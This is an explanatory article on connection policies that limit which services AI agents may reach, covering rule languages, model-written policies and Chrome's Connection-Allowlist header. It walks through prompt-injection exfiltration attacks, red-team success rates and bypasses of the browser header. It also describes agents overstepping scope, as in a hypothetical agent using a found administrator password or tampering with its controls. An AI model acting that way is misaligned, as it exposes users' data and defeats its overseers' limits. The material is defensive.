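# Connection policies for AI agents: which services an agent may reach, who authorises it, and how misuse is contained

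## What a connection policy decides, and why AI agents need one

A connection policy is a set of enforced rules on which services an AI agent may contact, on whose authority and within what limits. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and network connections. Many agents can access a person's mail, files or money, so one connection to the wrong place can do serious harm. Strangers can influence which connections the model chooses by sending it text.

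No single standard is called a connection policy. The term here covers browser rules, network filters, authorisation protocols, registries of agents, and gateways that inspect each call. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list six standards that might each do part of the job: connecting agents to tools, granting limited access, passing on who has logged in, giving running programs a cryptographic identity, creating and deleting accounts, and expressing access rules. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still solicits comments and treats a draft project description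 as future work. Protocols for agents are also unsettled. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, count at least three partly overlapping efforts, driven by Anthropic, Google and Cisco. Their document is an individual draft with no formal standing at the internet's standards body.

### The parts of a decision

"User agent" is an old term for software that acts for a person on a network. A browser is one, and so is an AI agent working for a person. An AI service is anything an agent reaches over a network to do its work: a model, another agent, or a tool server, which offers functions such as "file an expense claim". *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats the agent as another client sending requests to remote servers. Most of the vocabulary of ordinary access control therefore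 applies to agents too.

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. South notes that when an agent acts for someone, the service has to authenticate both the agent's software and the human who delegated the task. Authorisation then has to determine whether this agent may take this action for this person now. A connection policy also determines whether the agent may reach this destination at all.

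The simplest rule is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or callers. Under default deny, the system refuses everything not on the list. A blocklist permits everything except known bad addresses, so an attacker can get round it by registering a new address. Default deny follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a common arrangement that violates this principle, in which an agent holds one powerful account and can act for any user in the organisation. They would give the agent a credential that covers only the user it is serving, so that a mistake or a malicious instruction cannot reach anyone else's data.

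Written rules block connections only if something enforces them. NIST's *Glossary* separates the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. In rough outline, when an agent's model produces a request to contact a server, the enforcement point holds the request and sends the decision point the caller, the destination and whatever else the rules refer to. The decision point returns an answer, and the enforcement point opens the connection or drops it. Both may be in one program or in separate organisations, but the enforcement point has to be on every route the agent could use. An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "never contact unknown servers" is not an enforcement point, because only the model applies it, and the model might disregard it.

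### What differs from ordinary software

A conventional expense program contacts the servers that its developers or administrators configured, so somebody can list them before installation, and a connection to anywhere else suggests a bug or a break-in. An agent, by contrast, chooses which servers to contact at run time. In one of Rosenberg and Jennings's examples, a traveller authorises an agent to use two airline accounts. The agent does not know in advance which functions either airline offers, so it has to discover them and work out how to use them.

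Instructions to agents are also looser. South contrasts a button click, which is a clear and auditable grant of intent, with a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice, from which the agent has to infer what the user wants and how much authority the request gives it.

This makes least privilege hard to apply. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and they leave the question open. Too narrow a grant makes the agent fail at legitimate work, while a generous one includes excess access that an attacker can use. The difficulty depends on the agent. An agent that files expenses needs a handful of destinations, which an administrator could list in a few minutes, but nobody can list in advance the destinations needed by an agent that researches suppliers across the open web.

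The second difference, which is more serious for security, is that text the agent reads can change what it does next. A language model takes in both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In an example from Fortune (2025), commands on a web page, invisible to a human reader, tell an agent to share a user's emails. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the same attack "agent hijacking". Its examples of the harm include exfiltration, the sending of private data to a party who should not have it.

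### Alice's expense agent

Suppose Alice works for a mid-sized company and has an agent that handles her travel expenses. It reads her mail to find receipts and files claims through the company's finance tool server. When an invoice is missing, it contacts an agent run by the travel firm that booked the trip.

Alice's agent reads an email that looks like a hotel newsletter. The email has a line near the bottom that Alice never sees because it is white text on a white background. It is an instruction for whoever is processing the message to send all of Alice's receipts to a server that neither she nor her company has ever used.

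Rosenberg and Jennings warn that a malicious agent could also inject instructions into any agent that talks to it, so the same instruction could arrive in a reply from the travel firm's agent instead of an email. The attack in the email is fairly easy to block because it uses an unknown server. It would be harder to block if the email told the agent to misuse the finance server, which the agent is allowed to contact. The agent would then be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

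*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 leading models obey planted instructions across 41 scenarios. The organisers scripted each conversation up to the point where the agent reads something from outside, and participants wrote one piece of that material, such as an email body or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and also kept it out of its final answer to the user. In one scenario, which is close to Alice's, a user asks the agent to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email gets it to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

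Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to Alice would know much less. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 attempts yield one success on average, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

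Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results in which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 38% of the time, so the attempts are evidently not independent, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed early in others.

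The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result from Anthropic's own tests, in which no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of slightly over 2%. The route of attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of Sol, in which about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in content that the agent processed. An agent that reads mail has to process content that could hide such attacks.

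Schneier on Security concludes that prevention is impossible in the general case, even as blocking improves in specific ones. Connection policies likewise assume that the model will sometimes follow text it shouldn't, and they limit what it can reach when it does.

### Three threats, and what the enforcement point can still trust

Even without prompt injection, an agent can make connections it should not. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives among the risks. It sets aside flaws that agents share with all software, such as weak authentication, but a connection policy has to deal with those too. For such a policy, it is useful to divide threats by what information about a request an enforcement point can still rely on.

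In the newsletter example, Alice's agent has read a deceptive message, but its software is not malicious, its keys are safe and its host machine is intact. The enforcement point can therefore trust that the request comes from Alice's agent and that the credentials are genuine. It can also trust rules fixed before the email arrived, provided that the agent cannot edit them. It cannot trust the choice of destination or the contents of the request. It should also disregard the agent's explanation because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, a hijacked model may invent a plausible reason for what it did.

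An attacker who has stolen the agent's keys can use them without manipulating the model. Many access tokens, the credentials that a caller presents with each request, work for whoever holds them, so a valid token does not prove who is calling. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some newer tokens work only if the caller also proves that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copied only the token cannot use it. This does not help if the attacker controls the whole host, because the private key is then compromised too, along with any filter or log on that machine.

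Only what the enforcement point keeps elsewhere remains trustworthy: its rules, clock, count of earlier requests and list of cancelled credentials. The enforcement point's location also matters because a thief who uses Alice's token from his own computer never passes through her company's outgoing network filter. The finance server, or something in front of it, has to catch him.

The remaining threat is that an agent may exceed its instructions, without any attacker involved, because doing so helps it finish the task. NIST's blog post warns that agents can try several paths to a goal in ways nobody predicted, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more access. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, says that in tests the UK's AI Security Institute saw the model pursue out-of-scope actions in a minority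 of cases, even when the task's limits were explicit.

Suppose the finance server rejects one of Alice's claims, and her agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and logs in with it. A scanner for injected instructions would find nothing, because there were none. The agent's own credentials still identify it reliably, but the administrator's login now identifies the wrong party. The agent might also tamper with the controls, since they keep it from finishing the task. The enforcement point's rules are dependable only if it runs where the agent has no permission to change them and no way to bypass it.

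### Where the attempt could fail

Back in Alice's mailbox, the agent has followed the hidden line and is about to contact the unknown server. Depending on how her company has set things up, any of five enforcement points could refuse:

- **Browser:** if the agent works inside a web page, the browser can block a request to a server that the page's rules do not permit.
- **Network:** a filter on outgoing traffic can drop the connection because the server is not on the company's allowlist.
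- **Authorisation server:** the system that issues access tokens can refuse one for an unknown server, which stops an agent that may connect only with a token.
- **Agent registry:** if the server presents itself as another agent, the registry can refuse the contact because it has no approved entry for it.
- **Gateway:** a program between the agent and its services can check the call against the policy and reject it before any receipt leaves.

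## How the rules are written and who writes them

Each of those five enforcement points needs rules to apply, and someone has to write them. A rule can have six parts: the caller, the destination, the action, the conditions under which the rule applies (such as the time, the amount or the current task), a limit on how much or how often, and an effect. The effect is usually to allow or deny the request, though some systems can also ask a person. A short policy for Alice's agent could look like this:

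| Rule | Caller | Destination | Action | Condition or limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's agent | Alice's mailbox | read | none | allow |
| 2 | Alice's agent | finance server | file a claim | up to €500 each, ten a day | allow |
| 3 | Alice's agent | finance server | file a claim | over €500 | ask Alice |
| 4 | Alice's agent | travel firm's agent | send a message | an invoice is missing | allow |
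| 5 | any company agent | any agent outside the company | any | none | deny |

Suppose the agent makes three requests one morning. It first tries to send receipts to the server named in the fake hotel newsletter. No rule covers that server, so default deny blocks the request. It then files a claim for a €180 hotel bill, its third claim that day, which rule 2 allows. Finally, it tries to ask the travel firm's agent for a missing invoice. Rule 4 allows the message, but rule 5, which the company's administrator wrote to keep staff agents away from strangers, forbids it.

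### When two rules conflict

A policy language needs a fixed method for such cases. Under "deny overrides", one matching deny rule is enough to refuse the request. Under "first match", the system reads the rules from the top and applies the first that fits, as many firewalls do. Under "most specific match", the narrowest matching rule wins. The three methods treat rules 4 and 5 differently:

| Method | Rule 4 listed first | Rule 5 listed first |
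|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | deny | deny |
| First match | allow | deny |
| Most specific match | allow | allow |

First match is easy to follow in a short list, but in a long one, an administrator who inserts a line near the top can change the outcome of rules far below it. Most specific match makes exceptions easy to write, since rule 4 becomes an exception to rule 5, but it isn't always clear which rule is narrower. If rule 5 applied only at weekends, it would be narrower than rule 4 in time but broader in caller and destination, so the rule language would need a tie-break. Under most specific match, anyone who manages to add a narrow allow rule can also override a broader deny rule, which is a worry if a language model writes some of the rules.

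Deny overrides avoids these problems but blocks Alice's invoice request. To allow the request, the administrator has to write the exception into rule 5 itself, so that it denies contact with all outside agents except the travel firm's.

### What a tool can prove about a policy

Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses deny overrides. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain, each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names the caller, action and resource, and optional conditions. Rule 2 could look like this:

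```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"alice-expenses",
  action == Action::"fileClaim",
  resource == Server::"finance"
) when {
  context.amount <= 500 && context.claimsToday < 10
};
```

In Cedar, "principal" means the caller, and "context" holds facts that the application supplies with each request. Cedar has no "ask" effect, so the company's software would have to handle rule 3 itself. A Cedar rule also can't change anything when it runs, so another program has to count Alice's claims and pass in the total.

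The language deliberately excludes side effects and general loops, so evaluation always finishes and the order of the rules makes no difference. It is also simple enough for a program to translate rules into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

To compare two versions of a policy, the tool builds a formula that is true only for requests that one version allows and the other refuses. If the solver finds such a request, the developer gets it as a counterexample. If no such request exists, the versions agree on every possible request, which a finite set of tests could not establish.

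AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application in which one rule lets people view their own photos and anybody's public image files. A developer splits it into three rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, although the two look equivalent, because the forbid rule also locks owners out of their own private photos. The fix is to drop the blanket forbid rule and put the privacy test in an "unless" clause.

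*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves the correctness of five such analyses. Two check whether a policy denies everything or allows everything. The other three compare two policies, checking whether the second allows everything the first does, whether they are equivalent, and whether they have no allowed request in common. A demonstration tool built on these analyses found redundant or overshadowed rules in three of eight example applications. Typical queries took under 40 milliseconds to solve, so a company could run the checks every time somebody edits a rule.

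For the proofs, Torlak assumes that the solver is correct and that requests fit the schema, which declares which callers, actions and resources exist and what attributes they have. In production, AWS runs a translation of the verified code. It compares the translation with the original on random inputs every day, but these tests don't prove that the two always behave the same way.

Errors at run time are another weak point. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. Ignoring a permit rule is safe because the request is then more likely to be denied. But if Cedar ignores a forbid rule because it reads an attribute that the request lacks, a matching permit rule can then allow the request. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against the schema before deployment, catches most of these errors, although a sum too large for the system to store can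 still cause one.

A solver can also check only the properties that someone has thought to state. It could prove that no single claim above €500 goes through without Alice's approval, but not whether €500 is a sensible limit, whether a receipt is genuine, or whether the agent has another route to the finance server that skips the check. Because Cedar decides each request separately, a hijacked agent could split a false €900 claim into two of €450. Under rule 2, it could file €5,000 of false claims a day.

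Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar prover for rules in Google's Common Expression Language, aimed at rules that AI agents write or rewrite. In one example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent drops a pair of brackets while tidying it up. The prover shows that port 443 is now open outside production too. The prover returns "Inconclusive" when a possible fault depends on a custom function that it cannot model, and it analyses nested data only to a set depth, so Google's claim of "mathematical certainty" is too strong.

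### Layers of rules, and files that only make requests

At least four parties have reasons to write rules for Alice's agent. Alice may want to stop it from reading letters from her doctor, and the developer may want to disable tools that nobody has tested. The administrator sets rules for the whole company, and the finance server applies its own rules to the requests it receives. In SAGA, a system for agents with different owners, each owner also lists the agents that may contact theirs.

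The simplest way to combine layers is to require every layer to allow a connection. A claim sent to the finance server already has to pass the company's outgoing rules and then the server's incoming ones. With this approach, though, any one party can block legitimate work.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead applies layers of rules in order of priority. The system checks every tool call an agent makes, and it can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy, a simple kind of gateway. The company's rules come first, and a lower layer decides only the calls that no higher rule covers. The company's explicit bans therefore hold whatever Alice or a language model adds, but so do its explicit permissions. If the company's layer allows the agent to read all of Alice's mail, she cannot exclude her doctor's letters in a lower layer.

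Shi and colleagues state that adding a lower layer can never add to the calls that the top layer allows. Their algorithm contradicts this, since a lower layer may allow any call that the top layer doesn't mention. Only explicit bans are guaranteed to hold, so an administrator of such a system should write out the important prohibitions rather than rely on leaving calls off the allowed list.

A hand-written top layer can be short. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, a system with four mandatory policies. One bars untrusted agents from every tool above the lowest sensitivity level. It also stops them from reaching those tools through a trusted agent, which blocks one kind of confused-deputy attack. The paper does not claim that the four policies cover everything, and suggests adding local conditions, such as checking that an email address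 belongs to a trusted domain.

Websites can also publish rules for agents. A familiar example is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site wants automated crawlers to avoid. In *AGENTS.TXT*, Dutta (2025) proposed a stricter file for automated clients, which would have to verify a hash on its top line and treat a malformed file as a total ban. Both files depend on the client's cooperation, so neither can stop a crawler that never opens the file or a hijacked agent that reads it and ignores it.

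Dutta's draft expired in April 2026 without a revision, according to Cardillo (2026), who has reused its name for a different purpose. Cardillo's draft describes a file in which a site lists the protocols it supports, how agents can authenticate and how many requests it will accept. The IETF, the internet's standards body, hosts the draft among its working documents. A company could enforce either kind of file on its own agents by having its gateway read the file and refuse requests that go against it. The site's owner would still have no control over agents from companies that don't do this.

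### Policies that a language model writes for each task

Five rules are enough for Alice's agent because it does one job. A general assistant needs permission to send mail for some tasks, but during others that permission only helps an attacker. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that the minimum privileges of such an agent are known only once the user has specified the task. Nobody will write a new policy by hand for each request, so several research groups have a language model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it.

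*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a system of this kind called Conseca. When the user sets a task, a separate model receives the request, the tools' documentation and "trusted context", such as known email addresses and folder names. This model never sees the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there cannot influence it. For each tool function, it writes a rule setting out whether the agent may use the function and what patterns the arguments must match, with a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every command against those patterns.

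In a sample policy for answering urgent work emails, the agent may send mail only from Alice's account, only to the company's domain and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It may not delete anything. According to the stated reason, the recipient must be on the company's list of users, but the pattern for the address accepts any that contains "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net, which is at a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise the general problem, rely on experts to check that each reason matches its rule, and suggest replacing these patterns with a simpler notation.

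Conseca was tested on 20 file and email tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that banned all changes. The security test used one planted email, which told the reader to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Because the test used only one planted email, it demonstrates the defence but doesn't provide an attack success rate.

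Keeping the policy writer away from untrusted text also makes some tasks difficult. If Alice tells her agent to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email, Conseca has to write the policy without access to those instructions.

Progent handles this by letting the policy change during the task. A model writes the first version from the user's request alone, and after a tool call it may propose a new version in light of the result. Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

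A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. An SMT solver checks this. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a preset rule.

In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list requires the agent to read recent mail and post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction and proposes permission to send mail, the solver identifies this as another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. In tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a human approver would not face constant questions.

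Permissions are guaranteed never to grow without approval, but the first policy may still be too loose, or the approver may choose badly. An attacker could also abuse the automatic route by getting the model to remove a permission the task needs. That would leak nothing, but the agent would fail at its task.

### How well generated policies performed

Progent's main test used the AgentDojo benchmark, which *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how it works. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and Slack, and it places malicious text where outside content would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Fixed code then checks the simulated environment for changes such as a transfer of money, so the score doesn't depend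 on a language model's judgement.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Shi and colleagues report these attack success rates:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with careful human review | 0% |

The headline figure of 1.0% comes from approving every expansion automatically, a worst case meant to represent a user who agrees to everything. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to that figure, which measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. Refusing every expansion automatically was slightly safer. The 0% figure assumes that a reviewer rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address, but a busy person may not recognise one.

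Shi and colleagues plot task completion and say it was maintained both with and without attacks. Agents completed more tasks when the policy could be expanded than when the first policy was frozen. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all. Progent also helped an agent that was already fairly resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

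These results exclude two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different hotel. Shi and colleagues removed them because the user has permitted the agent to book a hotel.

### Whether to trust the model that writes the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that nothing guarantees a model-written policy will follow the principle of least privilege. Enforcement may be exact, but the model that writes the rules sometimes makes mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that in an earlier version of Progent, malicious tool results could cause the step that updates the rules to loosen them.

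The solver check answers the second objection only if someone reviews the expansions. Under automatic approval, an attacker only has to fool the model that writes the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, including text that told the model to allow all tools and an automated search for effective wording, and they report only marginal increases in attack success. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because AgentDojo's creators call their own attacks relatively simple and nobody in these tests kept devising new attacks by hand, as the participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition did.

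*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) replies that models can't be avoided altogether. If the task is to invite the person named in Bob's message to the channels listed there, the right permission is very narrow, but the system can't determine it until something has read the message. The paper concludes that at least one security checkpoint must use a learned model. This argument is persuasive for open-ended assistants but much less so for Alice's agent.

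AgentDojo may also understate the difficulty. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. A policy writer that ignores all outside text would block some legitimate work in AgentDyn, and one that accepts outside text has to tell good instructions from bad.

*ActGov* (2026) describes a different division of labour, in which the model only proposes rules. It drafts them from tool specifications, records of legitimate tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. A solver then checks the draft against fixed requirements, one of which forbids outbound network actions derived from untrusted injected content. The rules take effect only if the solver finds no counterexample. People still have to choose the requirements, but there are far fewer requirements than tasks. Alice's company could require that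 receipts never go to an unlisted server, and a draft rule that broke this requirement would fail the check before her agent opened the newsletter.

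## Limits enforced by the browser

The browser is the closest to Alice of the five places where the attack on her could fail. Browsers can limit connections in two ways. A website's developers can restrict the connections that its own pages open by writing rules in a header called Connection-Allowlist. A browser can also restrict which sites its built-in AI agent may read and act on. Chrome does this with a system that Google calls Agent Origin Sets, and works out the agent's limits afresh for each task.

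Both mechanisms build on the origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Browsers treat each origin as one security unit, so a script on a hotel's website cannot read Alice's webmail in another tab. This protection, the same-origin policy, mainly limits what a page can read from other origins and does much less to limit what it can send. Normally any page can request an image from any server, and the image's address can contain a card number or the text of an email.

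### The Connection-Allowlist header

Suppose the company's finance site has a page where an AI model charts Alice's spending. The model writes a short program, and the page runs it in her browser, with her receipts loaded, before anyone has read it. If a receipt contains a planted instruction, the program might draw the chart and also send her receipts to a stranger.

The site can prevent this with a header, a line of settings that a server sends along with a page:

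```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://api.finance.example/v1/*"); report-to=security
```

The parentheses contain the permitted destinations. The word `response-origin` stands for the origin that served the page, here `finance.example`. The quoted string is a URL pattern in which an asterisk matches anything. This one covers every address on the API server whose path starts with `/v1/`. Patterns can also cover all subdomains of a host or all of its ports. The last part specifies where the browser should send reports of violations.

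Under West's draft specification, *Connection Allowlists*, the browser reads the list from a page's header when the page arrives and attaches it to that page. Whenever code in the page asks for a connection, the browser compares the destination with each pattern on the list and allows the connection if any pattern matches. If none matches, the request fails with a network error before a connection opens, so no data leaves the machine. When the browser knows only a host name, as when a page asks it to look up a server's numerical address in advance, it allows the lookup if any pattern could match that host.

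Under the draft's rules, some mistakes in the header are safer than others. The browser skips an entry it cannot read, which is safe because a shorter list allows fewer connections. But if a developer forgets the parentheses, the browser creates no list and the page runs without restrictions. Empty parentheses block every connection.

Here is how the finance page's header would treat four requests from the AI-written program:

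| Request | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch `api.finance.example/v1/claims` | the quoted pattern | opens |
| Load an image from `collector.example`, with receipt data in the image's address | none | blocked |
| Send data to `api.finance.example/upload` | none, because the path is outside `/v1/` | blocked |
| Fetch `finance.example/go`, which redirects to `collector.example` | `response-origin`, for the first address only | the first request opens, but the browser does not follow the redirect |

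The program can still load the claims, so it can do its job. Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), which announced the feature's public test, lists AI-generated code as one of the main uses. A company can review its own developers' scripts, but it has no time to review a program that a model wrote a second ago. With the header, the company doesn't need to trust the program. Security researcher Scott Helme explains that the policy belongs to the document and applies to whatever code runs there. The program can't edit the list, because the list came from the server.

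The header helps only on sites that send it. It protects an honest site from malicious code in its own pages, but it doesn't protect a user who visits a malicious site, because that site would leave the header out.

### Redirects, video calls and testing

The fourth request in the table involves a redirect, a reply in which a server tells the browser to fetch a different address. Many sites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address a link contains, and an attacker can use such a page to send a request on to an address they choose. Helme explains that the default is strict because, once a request has left the browser, the server that receives it decides where it goes next.

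Sources differ on how strictly the default treats redirects. Report URI's *Connection Allowlist*, documentation from a company that collects violation reports, describes the default as refusing redirects to destinations that are not on the list. An engineer on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains in a change note reproduced in Mozilla's *Sync PR 58627* that the default blocks redirects regardless of destination. Chromium's tests confirm this, since they require even a redirect within one permitted origin to fail.

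The alternative setting, `redirects=allow`, permits redirects to any address. The first address still has to match, but the fourth request would deliver the receipts to `collector.example` if `/go` passed them along. West's draft had considered having the browser check every step of a redirect against the list, and it's a pity that Chromium chose a simple switch instead. A developer whose site relies on one harmless redirect has to rewrite that part of the site or give up the protection.

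WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in browsers, also has its own setting. It connects two browsers directly, and a page gets the other browser's address only during call setup, so the address can't be listed in advance. The header therefore either permits all WebRTC connections or blocks them all, according to a change note in Mozilla's *Sync PR 59539*. In its source code, Chromium (2025) blocks both redirects and WebRTC unless the header permits them.

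Chromium enforces the WebRTC block in two places. The process that runs the page's code blocks the connection, and the browser separately withholds the network sockets the connection would need. An attacker who takes over that process through a software bug should therefore still be unable to connect.

A list that is too short breaks the site. Google's *FedCM* (2026) warns that people may be unable to sign in through an outside identity provider if the site's list omits it. Developers can look for such problems with a second header, `Connection-Allowlist-Report-Only`, which reports each connection the list would have refused, without blocking it. Each report gives the page, the refused destination and the list in force. Helme advises collecting these reports, extending the list until they stop, and then switching to the enforcing header.

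Google's announcement illustrates report-only mode with an example that uses the enforcing header's name, so a developer who copied it would start blocking connections at once. Report URI stores only one report in ten by default, so a connection that the site makes once a month might not appear before the developer starts enforcing the policy.

### Ways around the list

West's draft describes several weaknesses in the header. The most important is that a list applies to one page, not to the whole origin. If another page on `finance.example` has a looser list, or none, the AI-written program could open that page in a new window and make its connection from there, because pages of the same origin can control each other. A site can prevent this by running the program in a sandboxed frame, a part of the page that the browser treats as having its own origin.

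Service workers create a similar gap. These are scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle requests for its pages, and each has its own list. A page with a strict list can use a service worker with a looser one to fetch something the page's own list blocks.

Data can also leave the page without using the network, because pages and frames can pass each other messages inside the browser, which the header doesn't restrict. If the finance page contains a chat widget from another company, the program could pass the receipts to the widget, which could then send them wherever its own rules allow.

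The list also identifies services by name, so an attacker who controls name lookups could make `api.finance.example` point to their own machine. West recommends listing only addresses that use encrypted connections, because the attacker would then also need a certificate for that name.

The code that checks addresses against the list exempts "local" ones such as `data:`, where the content is in the address itself and the browser contacts no server (Chromium, 2025). The exemption is less dangerous than it sounds because, according to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), when a page opens a local address, fetches from the new page remain subject to the original page's list.

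A promise to cover every connection is also hard to keep because browsers can connect in so many ways. When the public test was announced in March 2026, the check did not yet cover WebRTC, WebTransport or WebSocket, all of which a script can use to send data. Chromium's later tests include WebSockets, background images, preview pictures for videos, and links with stray spaces in the instruction to load a page early, any of which could have leaked data if the developers had overlooked it. The header cannot stop a program from misusing a destination on the list.

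### Comparison with Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that controls what a page may load and run. It has separate directives for different types of request, such as scripts, images and fonts. The `connect-src` directive covers connections that scripts open to exchange data.

If the finance site used only `connect-src` and permitted only the API server, the AI-written program could not post the receipts to `collector.example` directly. It could still load an image from `collector.example` with the receipts in the URL, because images come under a different directive. The site could prevent this with a rule for images or a general default. But West argues that sorting requests by type is the wrong approach to leaks, because data leaked through a font request does as much harm as data leaked through a script.

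West also objects that CSP has gaps, such as WebRTC and early address lookups. Connection-Allowlist covers both, as well as navigation, so the program cannot send the receipts out by navigating the tab to `collector.example`.

Google and Helme both recommend using the two headers together. CSP can stop an unknown script from running at all, which Connection-Allowlist is not designed to do. Blocking scripts helps less on the finance page, where the site deliberately runs the AI-written program and mostly needs to contain it.

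### Availability in Chrome and other browsers

Until August 2026, the header worked in Chrome only as an origin trial, a temporary test in which a site registers for a token that turns on an experimental feature for its visitors. The trial ran from Chrome 148 to Chrome 151. A guide from CentralCSP, a vendor of security tools, describes the header as available only through the trial.

Chrome's own pages show that Connection Allowlists are now a regular feature rather than an origin trial. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the release notes for the version released to the public on 25 August, lists them among the ordinary features and has a separate heading for origin trials. In a post published that day, Google (2026) states that "Chrome 152 ships Connection Allowlists", although the post still sends readers to the old trial page for instructions. Google's feature tracker for Chrome also lists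 them separately from new trials. According to Report URI, sites no longer need a token to use them.

The header ships in Chrome but is not a web standard. West's draft comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not on the consortium's standards track. Toreini, who reviewed it for the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, thought the goal good and the proposal sensible, but was concerned that no other browser maker had taken a position. West (2026) replied that neither Apple nor Mozilla had formally answered his requests, though there had been some productive side conversations. Chromium's March notice listed "No signal" for the engines behind Firefox and Safari.

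Mozilla's bug tracker has entries about the header marked "fixed" for Firefox 151 and 152, but they record only the automatic import of Chromium's tests, most of which Firefox fails. Microsoft has shown more interest. Its Edge browser uses Chromium's code, and Microsoft's *Connection Allowlists* lists a Microsoft trial that expired on 8 September 2026.

Browsers that do not support the header ignore it, so the AI-written program would run without this limit in Firefox. Alice's company can require its staff to use Chrome for the finance site. Developers of a public website can't require visitors to use a particular browser, so they should treat the header as an extra layer on top of CSP.

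### Extending the list to embedded content

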